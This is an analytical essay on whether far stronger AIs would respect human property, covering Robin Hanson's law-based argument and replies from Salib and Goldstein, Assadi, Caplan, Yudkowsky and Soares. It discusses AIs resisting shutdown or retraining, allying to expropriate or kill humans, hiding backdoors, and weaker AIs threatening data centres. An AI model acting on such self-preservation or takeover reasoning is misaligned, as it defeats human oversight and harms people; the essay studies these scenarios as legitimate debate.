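# Would far stronger AIs respect human property? Robin Hanson's answer and its critics

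## The question and what it assumes

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who has long written about what happens to people once machines can do their work. He expects machines to become far more capable than humans, but he thinks humans will still live well on rents, dividends and interest from what they own, as comfortable pensioners do now. He thinks the machines would keep paying because they and humans would live under the same law, which he considers more important than whether machines share human values. His critics ask why beings with overwhelming power would keep honouring the property claims of weaker humans.

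Property rights are enforceable claims to hold, use, sell and draw income from things. Expropriation means taking property from its owner without consent or fair payment, either by force or by changing the law. A rentier lives on income from property and sells no labour. In Hanson's forecast nearly every human becomes a rentier, so people's livelihoods would depend almost entirely on whether their property is expropriated.

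Some attribute the challenge to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, but no record of him putting it to Hanson has turned up. Their only episode together, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Robin Hanson*, came out in August 2020 and has no listed segment on AI or property. Publicity for Manifest, a forecasting conference in Berkeley in September 2023, named both men as guests, but no recording of such an exchange there has surfaced.

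Patel's own writing is closer to Hanson's position than the attribution suggests. In *give ais a stake in the future*, Patel assumes that AIs will outcompete humans economically, and concludes that humanity's whole stake in the future then depends on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving. This is true even for people who own nothing, because a government can pay them an income only if it can still tax the AIs. Patel noted in a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell that roughly 60% of what an economy produces now goes to people as wages. The rest goes to the owners of machines, land and companies. If the wage share falls to zero, people will have only income from what they own and from redistribution.

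Trammell and Patel (2025) argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would probably leave the descendants of today's most patient AI investors in control of the galaxies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dos Capital* that this assumes private property claims will hold forever and at any scale, and he collected similar reactions from others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, compared a human legal title in such a world to a crayon note reading "I OWN YOU" waved at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, added that property hasn't reliably survived changes of this size in the past.

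### The challenge, premise by premise

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. AIs become far stronger than humans.
2. Humans have no work left to sell that AIs want, but they still own valuable things, such as land, energy supplies, computer chips and shares.
3. Taking those things would cost the AIs little.
4. Agents take what they want when taking it is cheap.
5. So human property is not safe.

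Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that AIs will become much stronger. People disagree about the other premises, and it helps to know which one each reply rejects.

Someone who trusts AIs to care about humans rejects the claim that agents take whatever they can easily take. People often leave unguarded things alone out of decency or affection, and an AI with the right values might do the same. Patel thinks it is unwise to rely on this. He says that if Peru wanted a lasting deal with China, it would look for terms that rewarded China for keeping the deal and penalised it for breaking it, rather than try to make Xi Jinping and every later Chinese leader fall in love with Peru.

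A different reply is that humans will still have something to sell, so AIs would gain more by trading with them than by robbing them. Hanson favours another reply, which accepts that humans may have nothing to sell. He argues that AIs would need law to deal with one another, that the same law would protect humans, and that AIs would lose something they value by breaking it.

Patel relies on this last reply when he compares humans to retirees. He estimates that an American with a six-figure salary gives about a fifth of it to old people, and says the taxpayer does so because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse. He adds that the same taxpayer might well leave if the rate were 99%. The comparison is useful but a bit generous, because retirees vote and taxpayers expect to grow old themselves, so the arrangement depends on more than the inconvenience of defecting.

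### Being hired and being left alone

Discussions of this subject often conflate whether AIs would hire humans with whether they would let humans keep what they own. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, mocks the usual answers as successive levels of "cope". At the first level, people tell themselves that their labour will always be valuable; at the next, they give that up and tell themselves that their shares in AI companies will be. He is right that these are separate beliefs, and a good argument for one may not support the other.

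The standard argument that AIs would hire humans is comparative advantage. Being worse at everything doesn't by itself make someone unemployable. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 units of research or carry out 10 equipment inspections, and a person can produce one unit of research or carry out one inspection. For each inspection the AI does itself, it gives up 10 units of research it could have produced in that time, while the person gives up only one. If the AI gives the person 4 units of research to do an inspection, it saves 6, and the person gets 4 instead of the 1 they could have produced. Any amount between 1 and 10 units leaves both of them better off.

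This result is sound, and people who haven't seen it before tend to underrate it, but it has limits. One limit is that the saving has to exceed what the AI loses by dealing with a human. In the example, if briefing the person and checking the work takes four minutes of the AI's hour, the AI loses nearly 7 units of research, which is more than the 6 it saved. Patel argues that, in advanced economies generally, once firms have built their production around AIs that think thousands of times faster than people and talk to each other in their own formats, fitting a human in may cost more than the human adds. Trammell agreed, and added that a slow or unreliable worker on one step can lower the quality of the whole product or slow its production.

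The wage may also be too low to live on. The AI will pay up to 10 units of research for an inspection, but an hour of food, shelter and heating might cost 20. Paul Crowley, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, asks why anyone would employ him if a model did everything he does, better and faster, for less than it costs him to eat.

Suppose the same person also owns a plot of land with a power supply that could run the AI for an extra quarter of an hour in every hour, which is worth 25 units of research to the AI. If the law is enforced, the AI has to rent the plot, and competition from other AIs will push the rent up towards 25, far more than the person's wage of 4. But the high rent also gives the AI a reason to seize the plot and get the 25 units without paying. Even if it then loses the person's inspections permanently, it gives up only 6 units an hour, for a net gain of 19.

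In general, taking the property pays when

*R* > *g* + *C*,

where *R* is the income the owner would have kept, *g* is what the AI gains by hiring the owner, and *C* is every other cost of the taking: the fight, the punishment, the damage to a legal order that the AI itself uses. Comparative advantage shows at most that *g* is above zero. It has no bearing on how large *R* is, and in a world where land and energy can run machines of enormous productivity, *R* could be very large indeed.

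Even this comparison favors the trade argument too much, because an AI can rob people and still trade with them. People who have lost their land can still inspect equipment, and will probably do it for less because they no longer have rental income. The AI loses *g* only if taking the land kills them, drives them away or starts a war. So comparative advantage gives an AI some reason to keep useful people alive and working, but much less reason to let them keep their land.

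### Salib and Goldstein's peace through trade

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, have built the trade reply into a formal model. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Virginia Law Review, 2026), they propose that AIs should have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harms done to them, as corporations already do. These rights are meant to protect humans by giving AIs a reason not to attack them.

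Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. An AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth much less to it than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, so the company has strong reason to switch the AI off or retrain it. A capable AI can foresee this and has reason to resist. It can also foresee that police, courts and perhaps armies would back the company, which gives it a reason to disable humans in general. Salib and Goldstein allow each side two moves, "attack" and "ignore". Humans might attack by shutting down or retraining the AI, and the AI's attacks could extend to mass violence. Whoever attacks tries to defeat the other side completely, because a partly defeated opponent may strike back.

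The result is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best for itself by attacking and both end up worse off than if neither had. Some invented payoffs show the pattern, with the humans' payoff first in each pair:

| | AIs ignore | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans ignore** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AIs hold back, the humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AIs attack, the humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. The AIs face the same payoffs. So both sides attack and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

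A treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other wouldn't help, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that giving AIs only a right not to be switched off would help much. Humans couldn't credibly promise to honour it as AIs grew stronger, and they would lose about as much from it as AIs gained. But ordinary contracts, such as one in which humans supply computing power in return for a cancer cure, are small enough for a court to enforce. Both sides gain from such contracts, and they can make billions of them.

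An attack ends all that future trade. Suppose trade adds 10 to what each side gets from peace, so that the top left cell becomes 13, 13. A side that expects peace now gets 13 by keeping it and only 5 by launching a surprise attack. A side that expects to be attacked should still attack first, since 1 beats 0, so with these numbers war remains possible if each fears the other enough. Salib and Goldstein also give law a role in shaping these expectations, as a Schelling point, an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to. Rights also give AIs something to lose, so fines and other penalties can start to deter them.

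But the argument depends on that added 10, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace through trade assumes each side has something valuable to offer the other. They think comparative advantage will give humans something to offer for longer than most people expect. They also limit their main claims to AIs of "moderate power", roughly human-level with wide margins either way. An AI that could reliably overpower humanity may need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. Without the added 10, the original dilemma returns. If humans are also too weak to hurt anybody, there is no dilemma, because the AIs have no human attack to fear and simply compare 5 with 3.

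Humans might still be able to trade with what they own once their work is worthless. In Salib and Goldstein's own example, humans pay in computing power, which is property. Patel likewise points out that humans enter the age of advanced AI holding nearly all the computers, capital and factories, and that AI-run companies could grow much faster by leasing car plants than by building a civilisation from scratch in the desert. This gives humans a good bargaining position only while AIs are too weak to seize the plants. AIs have reason to pay rent only if they can't simply take the property, so an argument that they will respect human property because they want to rent it assumes its conclusion.

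If humans live off their assets, then *C*, the cost of the taking itself, has to be what deters AIs from expropriating them. Hanson relies mainly on this cost, and so does Guive Assadi in *The case for AI property rights*, who thinks expropriating humans would make every AI fear being next.

### One AI or many

That kind of loss depends on there being several AIs. An AI with no rivals has nobody to make contracts with and nobody to fear except humans, and if humans are weak, it loses almost nothing by robbing them. This is why an old argument about the speed of AI progress matters to property. In a fast takeoff, also called "foom", one AI system improves itself so quickly that it soon outmatches the rest of the world. If that happens, a law that developed to keep the peace among many AIs loses its purpose.

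Hanson thinks a disaster of this sort is very unlikely. In an interview with the political writer Richard Hanania, he put the chance of a fast takeoff ending the world at below 1% (Hanania, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*). Patel also pictures many actors, at least at first, with thousands of firms gradually becoming mixtures of human and AI workers.

A slow takeoff may not guarantee many independent parties, though. Salib and Goldstein model AIs as a single player, and they think this may be accurate. The first human-level system could run as millions of copies, and if those copies had identical goals and could coordinate, they would in effect be one decision-maker. Salib and Goldstein also think it plausible that the first such system would crowd out investment in others. Such copies would have little need for courts to settle disputes among themselves, even if they had arrived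 gradually.

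## Hanson's answer: shared law matters more than shared values

Hanson set out his answer in October 2009 in *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He had just asked his law and economics students what sort of future robots they wanted, and most wanted weak ones: short, stupid, short-lived and easily killed. At a workshop around the same time, two dozen people who had thought much harder about AI were willing to accept powerful robots, but mostly agreed that the robots' having the right values was very important. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point.

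He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and pick another. Most would want a place with demand for their skills, cheap goods and little risk of theft or violence. Few would look for a nation of stupid and sickly people, or choose by how residents answer survey questions about their values. Someone moving to retire would worry less about demand for their skills, but just as much about theft. Hanson thinks humans will be in the retiree's position once robots are vastly more capable.

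The argument has four steps:

1. People live peacefully beside others whose values they don't share, because law settles their disputes.
2. Capable AIs will have disputes with one another and will need law to settle them.
3. If AIs use the same law among themselves as they use with humans, they will respect human property.
4. Humans who keep their property can live on their savings, even with no skills to sell.

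Hanson grants that the tastes of the strangers we live beside matter a little. Newcomers who like hiking make the trails more crowded for other hikers, while newcomers who like the same food as we do lead more shops to stock it. He also says newcomers could be a real threat, because they might vote to overturn the law if there are many of them, or revolt if they are very unhappy. Both worries are more serious for AIs than for immigrants, because AIs could come to outnumber humans many times over.

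Another advantage of law is that outsiders can check whether someone obeys it. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson on LessWrong, illustrates this with companies, which are already more capable than any one person. It is hard to find out whether a company gives its staff proper toilet breaks, and nearly impossible to find out whether its policy on breaks is the best one by some agreed set of values. The reply concedes that AIs that wanted to please humans would be far better than AIs that merely traded with them, and that values probably matter most if a single AI takes control almost at once.

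One of Hanson's readers asked why, if engineers can build AIs that value obeying the law, they shouldn't build in other good values too. The question is fair because "law-abiding" can mean two things. It can be a trait of the AI, in which case it is one more value that engineers have to instil, with all the usual difficulty, or it can describe an AI that obeys the law because it would lose too much by breaking it. Hanson uses both senses. He told Hanania in 2023 that people should want AIs "designed and habituated" to follow social rules, which sounds like a trait. But most of his argument is about what AIs would lose by breaking the law. He needs that argument because, if he relied on the trait alone, he would hold the same position as the people at the workshop.

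### Why nobody robs retirees

Many of the comments on Hanson's post were about robots exterminating humans. He replied the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, quoting his 1994 essay on uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. There he asks why short people don't rise up and kill all the tall people. He answers that blond people might be the next victims, nobody knows where the killing would end, and some of the short people's best friends are tall.

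He then applies this to retirees. Everyone else could agree to kill them and take their savings, and would probably succeed. Hanson gives several reasons why nobody tries. Organising the robbery would take a lot of effort, so the victims would have to own enough to make it worthwhile. Doing it once would make it easier to do again, and each robber would have more reason to fear being the next victim. Victims with connections throughout society would hear of the plan early, retaliate against whoever proposed it and suggest other victims instead. Their deaths would also disrupt the lives of everyone who dealt with them.

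A simple calculation shows how far the fear of being next can go. Suppose humans own a fraction *h* of all wealth, and everyone else seizes it and shares it out in proportion to what they already have. Each robber's wealth grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*). Suppose the robbery also adds a probability *p* that any given robber later loses everything in the same way. On average a robber ends up with

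(1 − *p*)/(1 − *h*)

times its original wealth, so the robbery pays only if *p* is smaller than *h*. If humans own 1% of everything, an added risk of just over 1% is enough to deter the robbers. If humans own half of everything, the added risk has to exceed 50%. This leaves out the cost of organising the robbery, and it treats the robbers as caring only about their average wealth. Still, it suggests that humans would be a more tempting target while they own most of the world than after their share has shrunk.

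Hanson thinks people underrate these motives. In *Retiring Humans* he describes a talk he gave to about 70 retired people, many of whom still thought that only empathy stops others from killing retirees for their belongings. He is right that there are other reasons, but his own list includes harm to people who care about the victims or think the killing immoral, and retirees are the parents and former colleagues of the people who could rob them. Without those ties, retirees' safety would depend more on the other reasons, and nobody has measured how well those would protect them alone.

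In the 1994 essay, Hanson also argues that wars between neighbouring nations, revolts by ethnic minorities against governments run by other groups, and slave rebellions are more common than violence between groups that live mixed together. He therefore recommends letting uploads live and work among ordinary people, and lend and sell through the same institutions. He warns against banishing them to space or the seas, taxing them especially heavily, or treating them as property. Salib and Goldstein similarly propose giving AIs contract and property rights.

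If robots stay well integrated, gain power gradually and peacefully, and respect the common law at every step, Hanson sees no more reason for them to exterminate humans than for people now to exterminate everyone over 100. One reader objected that genocide has not been rare in the last two centuries. Hanson could answer that the victims were usually people whom others had already set apart, but then his conclusion depends heavily on robots actually being integrated.

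### Paying the young to keep old loyalties

Hanson developed the legal side of this in two replies to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had written a paper on machines more intelligent than humans. In the first, in April 2010, he recommended playing down the distinction between "them" and "us" and having both groups use the same or similar institutions to keep the peace. In the second, which he summarises in *Chalmers Reply #2*, he wanted courts to enforce retirement and bequest contracts strictly, so that older generations could save for their later years and pay younger ones to keep up particular loyalties.

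For example, a woman might leave shares to a company run by AIs, on condition that it pays her grandchildren a pension and keeps a certain park open. Even if the AIs didn't care about the grandchildren or the park, they would keep the contract because they want the shares, and because breaking it could set off a wider collapse in contract-keeping, on which their own dealings depend. Hanson hopes that long and consistent enforcement would entrench the practice enough that later generations would be reluctant to change it.

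Chalmers's ideal was a proof that AI systems, and any systems they go on to create, will always have certain benign values. Hanson thinks even attempting this would take very strict control over every later generation, whereas contracts across generations have many successful precedents. He admits that contracts won't work in every scenario.

The precedents are also less encouraging than Hanson suggests. As he explained to Hanania, the law doesn't let people leave their money to a foundation that reinvests all of it, because lawmakers didn't want the dead to rule the economy. So the living have already limited what earlier generations can do with their wealth, and contract law didn't collapse.

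### The em economy

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes one version of the machine future in detail. An em is a working copy of a particular human brain, run on a computer. It has the habits and skills of the person scanned, and anyone with the file, the hardware and the legal right can make another copy.

Cheap copying drives wages down. Suppose the hardware and power for one em cost $1 an hour, and a job pays $50. Running another copy earns $49 an hour above its cost, so people and ems keep making copies until there are so many workers that the pay falls close to $1. Hanson estimates that once there are 1,000 scanned humans to choose from, and 1,000 useful ways of tweaking them, nearly all wages will be within about a factor of four of what an em costs to run. Skill gives little protection because, as he points out in a passage from the book quoted on the economics site Econlib, the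 most skilled ems can be just as plentiful as any others. Humans who need food and a house can't live on such wages, so they have to retire.

Copying also speeds up growth. Factories today can make machines quickly, but new workers take about twenty years to raise. In an em economy, factories can make workers as fast as they make other equipment. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that output might double roughly every month, compared with every 15 years now.

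If the economy doubled every month, a $100,000 fund that kept pace would double 12 times in a year and grow 4,096-fold, to about $410 million. At today's rate of growth, 12 doublings take 180 years. Hanson expects humans as a group to do less well than this, because he thinks their share of all wealth will fall. But people can still get rich while their share falls. If the same fund doubled only every two months, it would reach $6.4 million by the end of the year, while its share of the economy fell to a sixty-fourth of what it had been.

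Ordinary humans would start in a strong position because they originally own everything from which the em economy grows. In the book, Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that they will become this world's retirees, which is weaker than a forecast. He is equally cautious in the chapter summary, where he writes that humans "might" become like retirees and that their outcomes are harder to predict because they are marginal to the em world.

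He is also vague about how long human property would last. He told Paula Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that the em era might last only a year or two, and that something else might then follow, "I know not what." A typical em runs about 1,000 times as fast as a human, so it would live through 1,000 to 2,000 years in that time, and human property claims would have to survive all of that em history. In the book, Hanson says that instability in em civilisation limits how long slow retirees can expect to live, and he counts humans among the slow.

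People who own nothing gain nothing from this growth, since 4,096 times zero is zero. According to a summary by the Future of Work Podcast (2016), people without money probably wouldn't survive, though this would depend on how different places shared what they had. Hanson's advice to Klein was to make sure beforehand that everyone has assets or insurance to cover their needs. His argument about law is therefore about the safety of owners, and it doesn't show whether anyone would support people who own nothing.

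Bryan Caplan, an economist and Hanson's colleague at George Mason, asked him to score some possible futures and published the answers on Econlib. Hanson gave 5 to a future in which civilisation reaches the em stage, and 4.9 to one in which biological humans die out a year after that. Caplan thought such an extinction would be the worst thing that had ever happened. Judging by these scores, Hanson regards the loss of human property as a small part of what is at stake, though the scores don't bear on whether that property would be safe.

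### From ems to other AIs

When he wrote the book, Hanson expected AI software to be less than halfway to human-level abilities by the time ems arrived. Software has since come much further than that, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. The AIs now in question are not ems, so it matters how much his case depends on ems being copies of people.

In a list of objections on Econlib, Caplan complained that Hanson's whole book tacitly assumes that ems are just as human as its readers. He thought that if Hanson had been neutral on this, about half the book would have dealt with biological humans, and he estimated that about 2% did.

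Caplan also argues that AIs with human-like minds are the dangerous kind. He expects humans to stay in charge of politics and business and keep their property if AIs have robot-like psychologies. If AIs think like people, he thinks they will probably do terrible things to the first generation of humans to meet them. He points out that humans in Hanson's scenario would be vastly outnumbered, own most of the wealth and contribute nothing.

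Caplan's main reason is speed. Ems would live through years in a single calendar day, so even a small risk of conflict in each em generation would add up quickly for humans. Suppose an em generation lasts 25 subjective years, ems run 1,000 times as fast as humans, and each generation has a 1% chance of turning on the humans. Forty generations would pass in a calendar year, and the chance that at least one turns on the humans would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Over two years, it would be about 55%. The 1% is invented, and Hanson would object to holding it constant, since he expects legal practices to become harder to break as they age. Caplan expects the risk to rise, because ems would soon have an identity and a social life of their own.

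Hanson's book is in tension with his earlier advice. In a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson describes humans living far from the em cities, the kind of separation he warned about in 1994. Friendship between humans and ems would also be difficult, because one minute of human speech would feel like nearly 17 hours to a typical em, unless the em listened at a much slower speed. Hanson does recommend mixing em and human institutions, so the two groups might share banks and courts while hardly knowing each other.

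Ems do have one reason to protect human savings that other AIs may lack. Hanson expects an em's mind to grow inflexible with experience, so that after a few centuries of its own time it can't compete with younger ems and has to retire, usually to a slower and cheaper speed. Working ems would therefore expect to become slow retirees living on their investments, as humans would be, and a precedent for robbing slow retirees would threaten their own retirement. An AI that doesn't age, or that its owner replaces with a newer version, doesn't have this reason to protect human savings.

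Hanson didn't assume that everything about ems would carry over to other kinds of AI. In *AI as Software Broad Analysis* (2015), a grant proposal to the Future of Life Institute, he planned a separate study of AI as software, arguing that solutions to safety problems should depend on context. Hanson's book on ems also leaves aside later eras in which stranger minds might dominate, as a review on the blog Bayesian Investor (2016) noted.

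On the podcast Bankless in April 2023, Hanson explained why he extended the argument. He said companies will build AIs for profit and will mostly put them in social positions that humans held before. An AI lawyer has to talk to clients somewhat as a human lawyer would, and an AI housekeeper has to work in a human house. He therefore expects AIs to start out adapted to human society, including its rules.

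This is a good reason to expect AIs to deal smoothly with human customers, but a weaker reason to expect them to rely on human courts when they deal with each other, as step three of the argument requires. Hanson also told the hosts that he wasn't promising any limit on how different these descendants might become.

Hanson's other reason applies even if AIs are nothing like humans. Getting billions of people and millions of firms and agencies to cooperate is already hard, and Hanson complained that people who predict disaster simply assume AIs will have no such trouble. He thinks that if there are many AIs with diverging goals, they will need something like property rights to keep the peace, and could plausibly rely on the same legal institutions with humans. Humans could then sit in their "retirement corner" and spend their savings while the AIs ignored them. On this view, the danger in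 Yudkowsky's scenario comes mainly from there being only one AI, and much less from its strange goals. I think this is the better of the two reasons, but it shows only that AIs would want some law, not that they would want one that covers humans.

In the Hanania interview, Hanson gave a chance of under 1% that Yudkowsky was completely right and everyone would die in the near future. That estimate doesn't cover a slower loss of property, or a war between humans and a world of many AIs. He also discussed property rights in AI for about two minutes on The Logan Bartlett Show's *So AI Is Not Going to Kill Us All?* in the same month as the Bankless interview.

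When the Bankless hosts asked Hanson about war, he said a conflict between humans and robots was "far more likely" than a takeover by a single superintelligent AI. He added that political coalitions are unstable and can form along many lines, such as age, profession or region, so some humans and some AIs might well end up allied against others. But he called a split between humans and robots "completely believable". In that case, AIs could still need law among themselves after they had stopped applying it to humans.

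## Could AIs rob humans and keep the law for themselves?

An AI with no rivals loses little by robbing weak humans. Once machines do every job better and more cheaply than humans, the AI may even gain from killing humans, because whatever replaces them will make better use of the land and energy.

This changes if there are many AIs and none is stronger than all the others together. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it likes until a stronger one forms, and the fighting hurts everyone. The AIs can escape this if those holding most of the power are ready to side with the victim in any smaller quarrel. An AI that robs a human then has to face the others, so the human's weakness hardly matters. *on owning galaxies*, which argues that human property would not outlast far stronger AI, objects that property rights always rest on violence and power. They do, but that power can belong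 to someone other than the owner, as when a shopkeeper who couldn't fight off a gang relies on the police.

To rob humans safely, AIs would therefore have to win over most of the powerful before anyone warned the rest. Any AI that heard of the plan could report it, and would risk punishment for keeping quiet. Three AIs that together held half the world's power might carry out such a plan easily, while millions of smaller ones would struggle. So humans have more to fear from power being concentrated in a few AIs than from how much stronger AIs are than humans.

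### Assadi and the fear of being next

Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs, argues that even AIs able to organise the robbery would have reason not to. If a group of AIs seized everything humans own, each of them would have to worry about being robbed next. Even an AI that kept its property would find less to buy, because others would stop working and investing. Assadi assumes that humans do no useful work and live entirely on income from their property, whereas Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to want human labour. Like them, he wants AIs to have contract and property rights.

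Assadi's example is Alaska, where property is worth about $1 trillion, excluding what the federal government owns. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war if Alaska resisted. He grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they hold back mainly because total expropriation would undermine trust in property everywhere.

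The Alaska example is weaker evidence than it seems. Shared equally, the loot would come to about $3,000 for each American outside Alaska, and few people would overturn the constitution for that. On average, robbers gain only if *p*, the added chance that they later lose everything, is smaller than *h*, the victims' share of all wealth. For Alaskans *h* is tiny, but humans will own nearly everything when the age of advanced AI begins. A fear of later losses that is strong enough to protect Alaskans might therefore not protect humans from AIs.

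AIs that rob humans could also lose money because they fear being robbed themselves, even if no one ever robs them. Suppose, as an invented example, that seizing human property makes AIs invest less, so that their wealth grows by 9% a year instead of 10%. If humans had owned 1% of everything, the robbers would be worse off within two years than if they had held back, though it would take about 76 years if humans had owned half.

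Assadi cites War Communism, the Bolshevik programme of 1918 to 1921, as evidence that such losses can be large. The programme nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and suppressed private trade. He told Daniel Filan, in episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (February 2026), that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost nearly 60% of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war after a ruinous world war, so confiscation can't explain all of the decline. The Bolsheviks also threatened almost everybody's property, whereas AIs would be considering selective expropriation, taking one group's property while everyone else's stays secure.

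In that early period humans are safe mainly because AIs are still too weak to rob them. The danger comes if AIs' strength grows much faster than their wealth. This supports Assadi's proposal. If AIs may not own anything, *h* legally stays at 100% however strong they become, and no AI has property of its own to lose. If they may earn and save, he expects them to acquire most of the world's property through wages and investment, and the human share might then be too small to be worth the risk of seizing.

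### Drawing the line at humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer this kind of argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They first doubt that there will be many independent AIs. One may get so far ahead that it dominates the rest, or several may build a joint successor to pursue a combination of their goals. Assadi accepts that property rights are a poor defence against a single dominant AI. Largely for this reason, he puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5% to 10% even if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they don't.

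Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that many AIs have a working legal system, and doubt that it would cover humans. A farmer who takes eggs from his hens doesn't get a reputation as a thief. Two AIs could likewise respect each other's property without agreeing that slow, weak primates own most of the Earth. They add that people didn't respect the property of dodos or, until fairly recently, of humans from other cultures. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* also considers many AIs of about equal strength, and predicts that they would join forces against humans even though their goals differ.

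If they are right, *p* could be very low. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI sees a 20% chance of losing everything if the robberies spread beyond humans, and no added risk if they don't. If humans own 1% of all wealth, the robbery pays only if the AI is more than 95% sure that the robberies will stop with humans. If humans own half, it pays even if the AI is certain that they will spread.

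If humans hold only a small share of property, then, AIs would need to be very confident that the robbery would stop at humans. Unfortunately, the line between humans and AIs is unusually clear. Every robber would know who the victims were, could expect other AIs to join in, and could treat the robbery as a special case, with no other group obviously next. This is why Hanson, in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, his first reply to Chalmers, wanted to play down the distinction. He argued that if humans and robots live intermingled, many natural alliances will include both. A wide range of AIs and part-human minds would blur the line further, while denying AIs all rights would sharpen it. Assadi points out that slave revolts have led to indiscriminate massacres of free people, as when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French in Haiti in 1804.

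Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that AIs could inspect each other's minds, or oversee the building of a third AI that both trust. An AI could then check directly whether its partners rob only humans, instead of guessing from their past conduct. Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. The objection is fair for present networks, but AIs might redesign themselves to be easier to read. Inspection also needn't be perfect. In the example with a 1% human share, it only has to raise an AI's confidence from, say, 80% to 96%.

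Yudkowsky and Soares compare human ownership to a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They can't say when or how the arrangement would collapse, but they predict that the city's humans would end up with nearly all the power. Assadi's argument depends on a fear of ending up in the weaker position, which the comparison leaves out because no human expects to turn into a mouse. By contrast, people with severe dementia own property that they can't manage, and others have a selfish reason to want the law to protect it, because they may develop dementia themselves. So it matters a great deal whether AIs would expect to end up in the position of humans.

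### AIs that expect to become obsolete

Assadi thinks they would. He imagines three grades of AI above humans, called A, B and C, with A the weakest. Filan suggested that AIs could take property only from those who are no longer useful. That would include humans, who produce nothing, but not the A AIs, who still do some of the work. Assadi answered that the A AIs would expect newer models to make them useless too, while they still had savings. They would then be in the same position as humans, and would have helped to establish that the useless lose their property.

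This reply works if AIs keep improving, an AI can't keep up with newer models, and it cares what happens to its savings after it stops working. Filan doubted that AIs would be unable to keep up, since engineers could design them to be easy to upgrade. Assadi asked why people couldn't upgrade humans as well, but human brains didn't evolve to be easy to upgrade, and Filan expects upgrading them to be harder.

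An AI might also escape the problem without changing. If it only wants as many paperclips as possible, it can spend its savings on a newer AI that wants the same thing, and hand over its property before it falls behind. It has reason to fear falling behind only if it can't be sure of building a stronger AI that shares its goals. Human engineers can't be sure of that now, and Assadi expects values to drift from one generation of AIs to the next, so the fear could be justified for some time. It would fade if AIs became good at passing on their goals.

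Assadi has a separate argument about the strongest AIs, which may have nobody to fear. Suppose, using Filan's split, that they make up 60% of the workforce and weaker AIs 40%. If the strongest AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might refuse to work for their old wages, and the extra cost could exceed the loot. Filan objected that the strongest AIs could wipe out the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers, which no human conqueror could do. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs might blow up their own data centre first. He added that small models will probably always suit simple, repetitive work, so the conquerors would have to build more of them anyway. But AIs that can build small models can presumably build ones that don't go on strike. The threat to destroy the data centre is the better answer, though it depends on the weaker AIs having physical control of the machines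 they run on.

### Cooperation that humans can't join

AIs might also come to work together in ways that humans can't follow. The AI researcher Katja Grace argued that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes if anyone could explain the job and the pay to them. Assadi borrows this example, but thinks the barrier is gone with AIs because they can communicate with humans. Filan replied that some future method of cooperation might be as far beyond humans as trade is beyond ants. Assadi answered that a man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand how Amazon organises itself, but his property is still safe from Amazon.

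Assadi adds the condition that both must have started out in the same system of property. The example also depends on a government stronger than either of them, which would punish Amazon for stealing the ice cream. Only other AIs could punish a far stronger AI, and better ways of cooperating might weaken their motive to do so. Assadi himself mentions one such method, simulating a prospective business partner in a thousand situations to see whether he would commit fraud. An AI that could do this would have little need to judge its partners by how they treat humans, and *p* would fall.

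Filan also worried that a robbery might happen even if it made no sense for any AI. He supposed that each AI has a 0.5% chance of attempting some expropriation, and that the first one makes others easier. If 100 AIs each had that chance independently, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 39%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought AIs might police one another. That is plausible against a lone robber, whom the majority can still punish, but it wouldn't protect humans if the majority had come to favor expropriation.

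### What conquerors took

Conquests are the nearest thing to a historical test of whether people can rob one group and keep the law for themselves. Assadi thinks they show that conquerors seldom take everything. He says the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands from before British rule until 1948. He told Filan that the Spanish kept the Aztec royals because it made the country easier to run. But that is a reason to spare useful people, and humans have no use in his scenario, so these cases support the argument from trade better than they support his.

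The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi. By his account, Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which would require perhaps a tenth of their land, and to give up most of the rest in semi-coerced sales. The Cherokees adopted the farming and a government similar to the American one. Andrew Jackson then broke the treaties, and the government took their land and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi calls this irrational, because it taught other tribes not to trust the United States and made later wars more costly.

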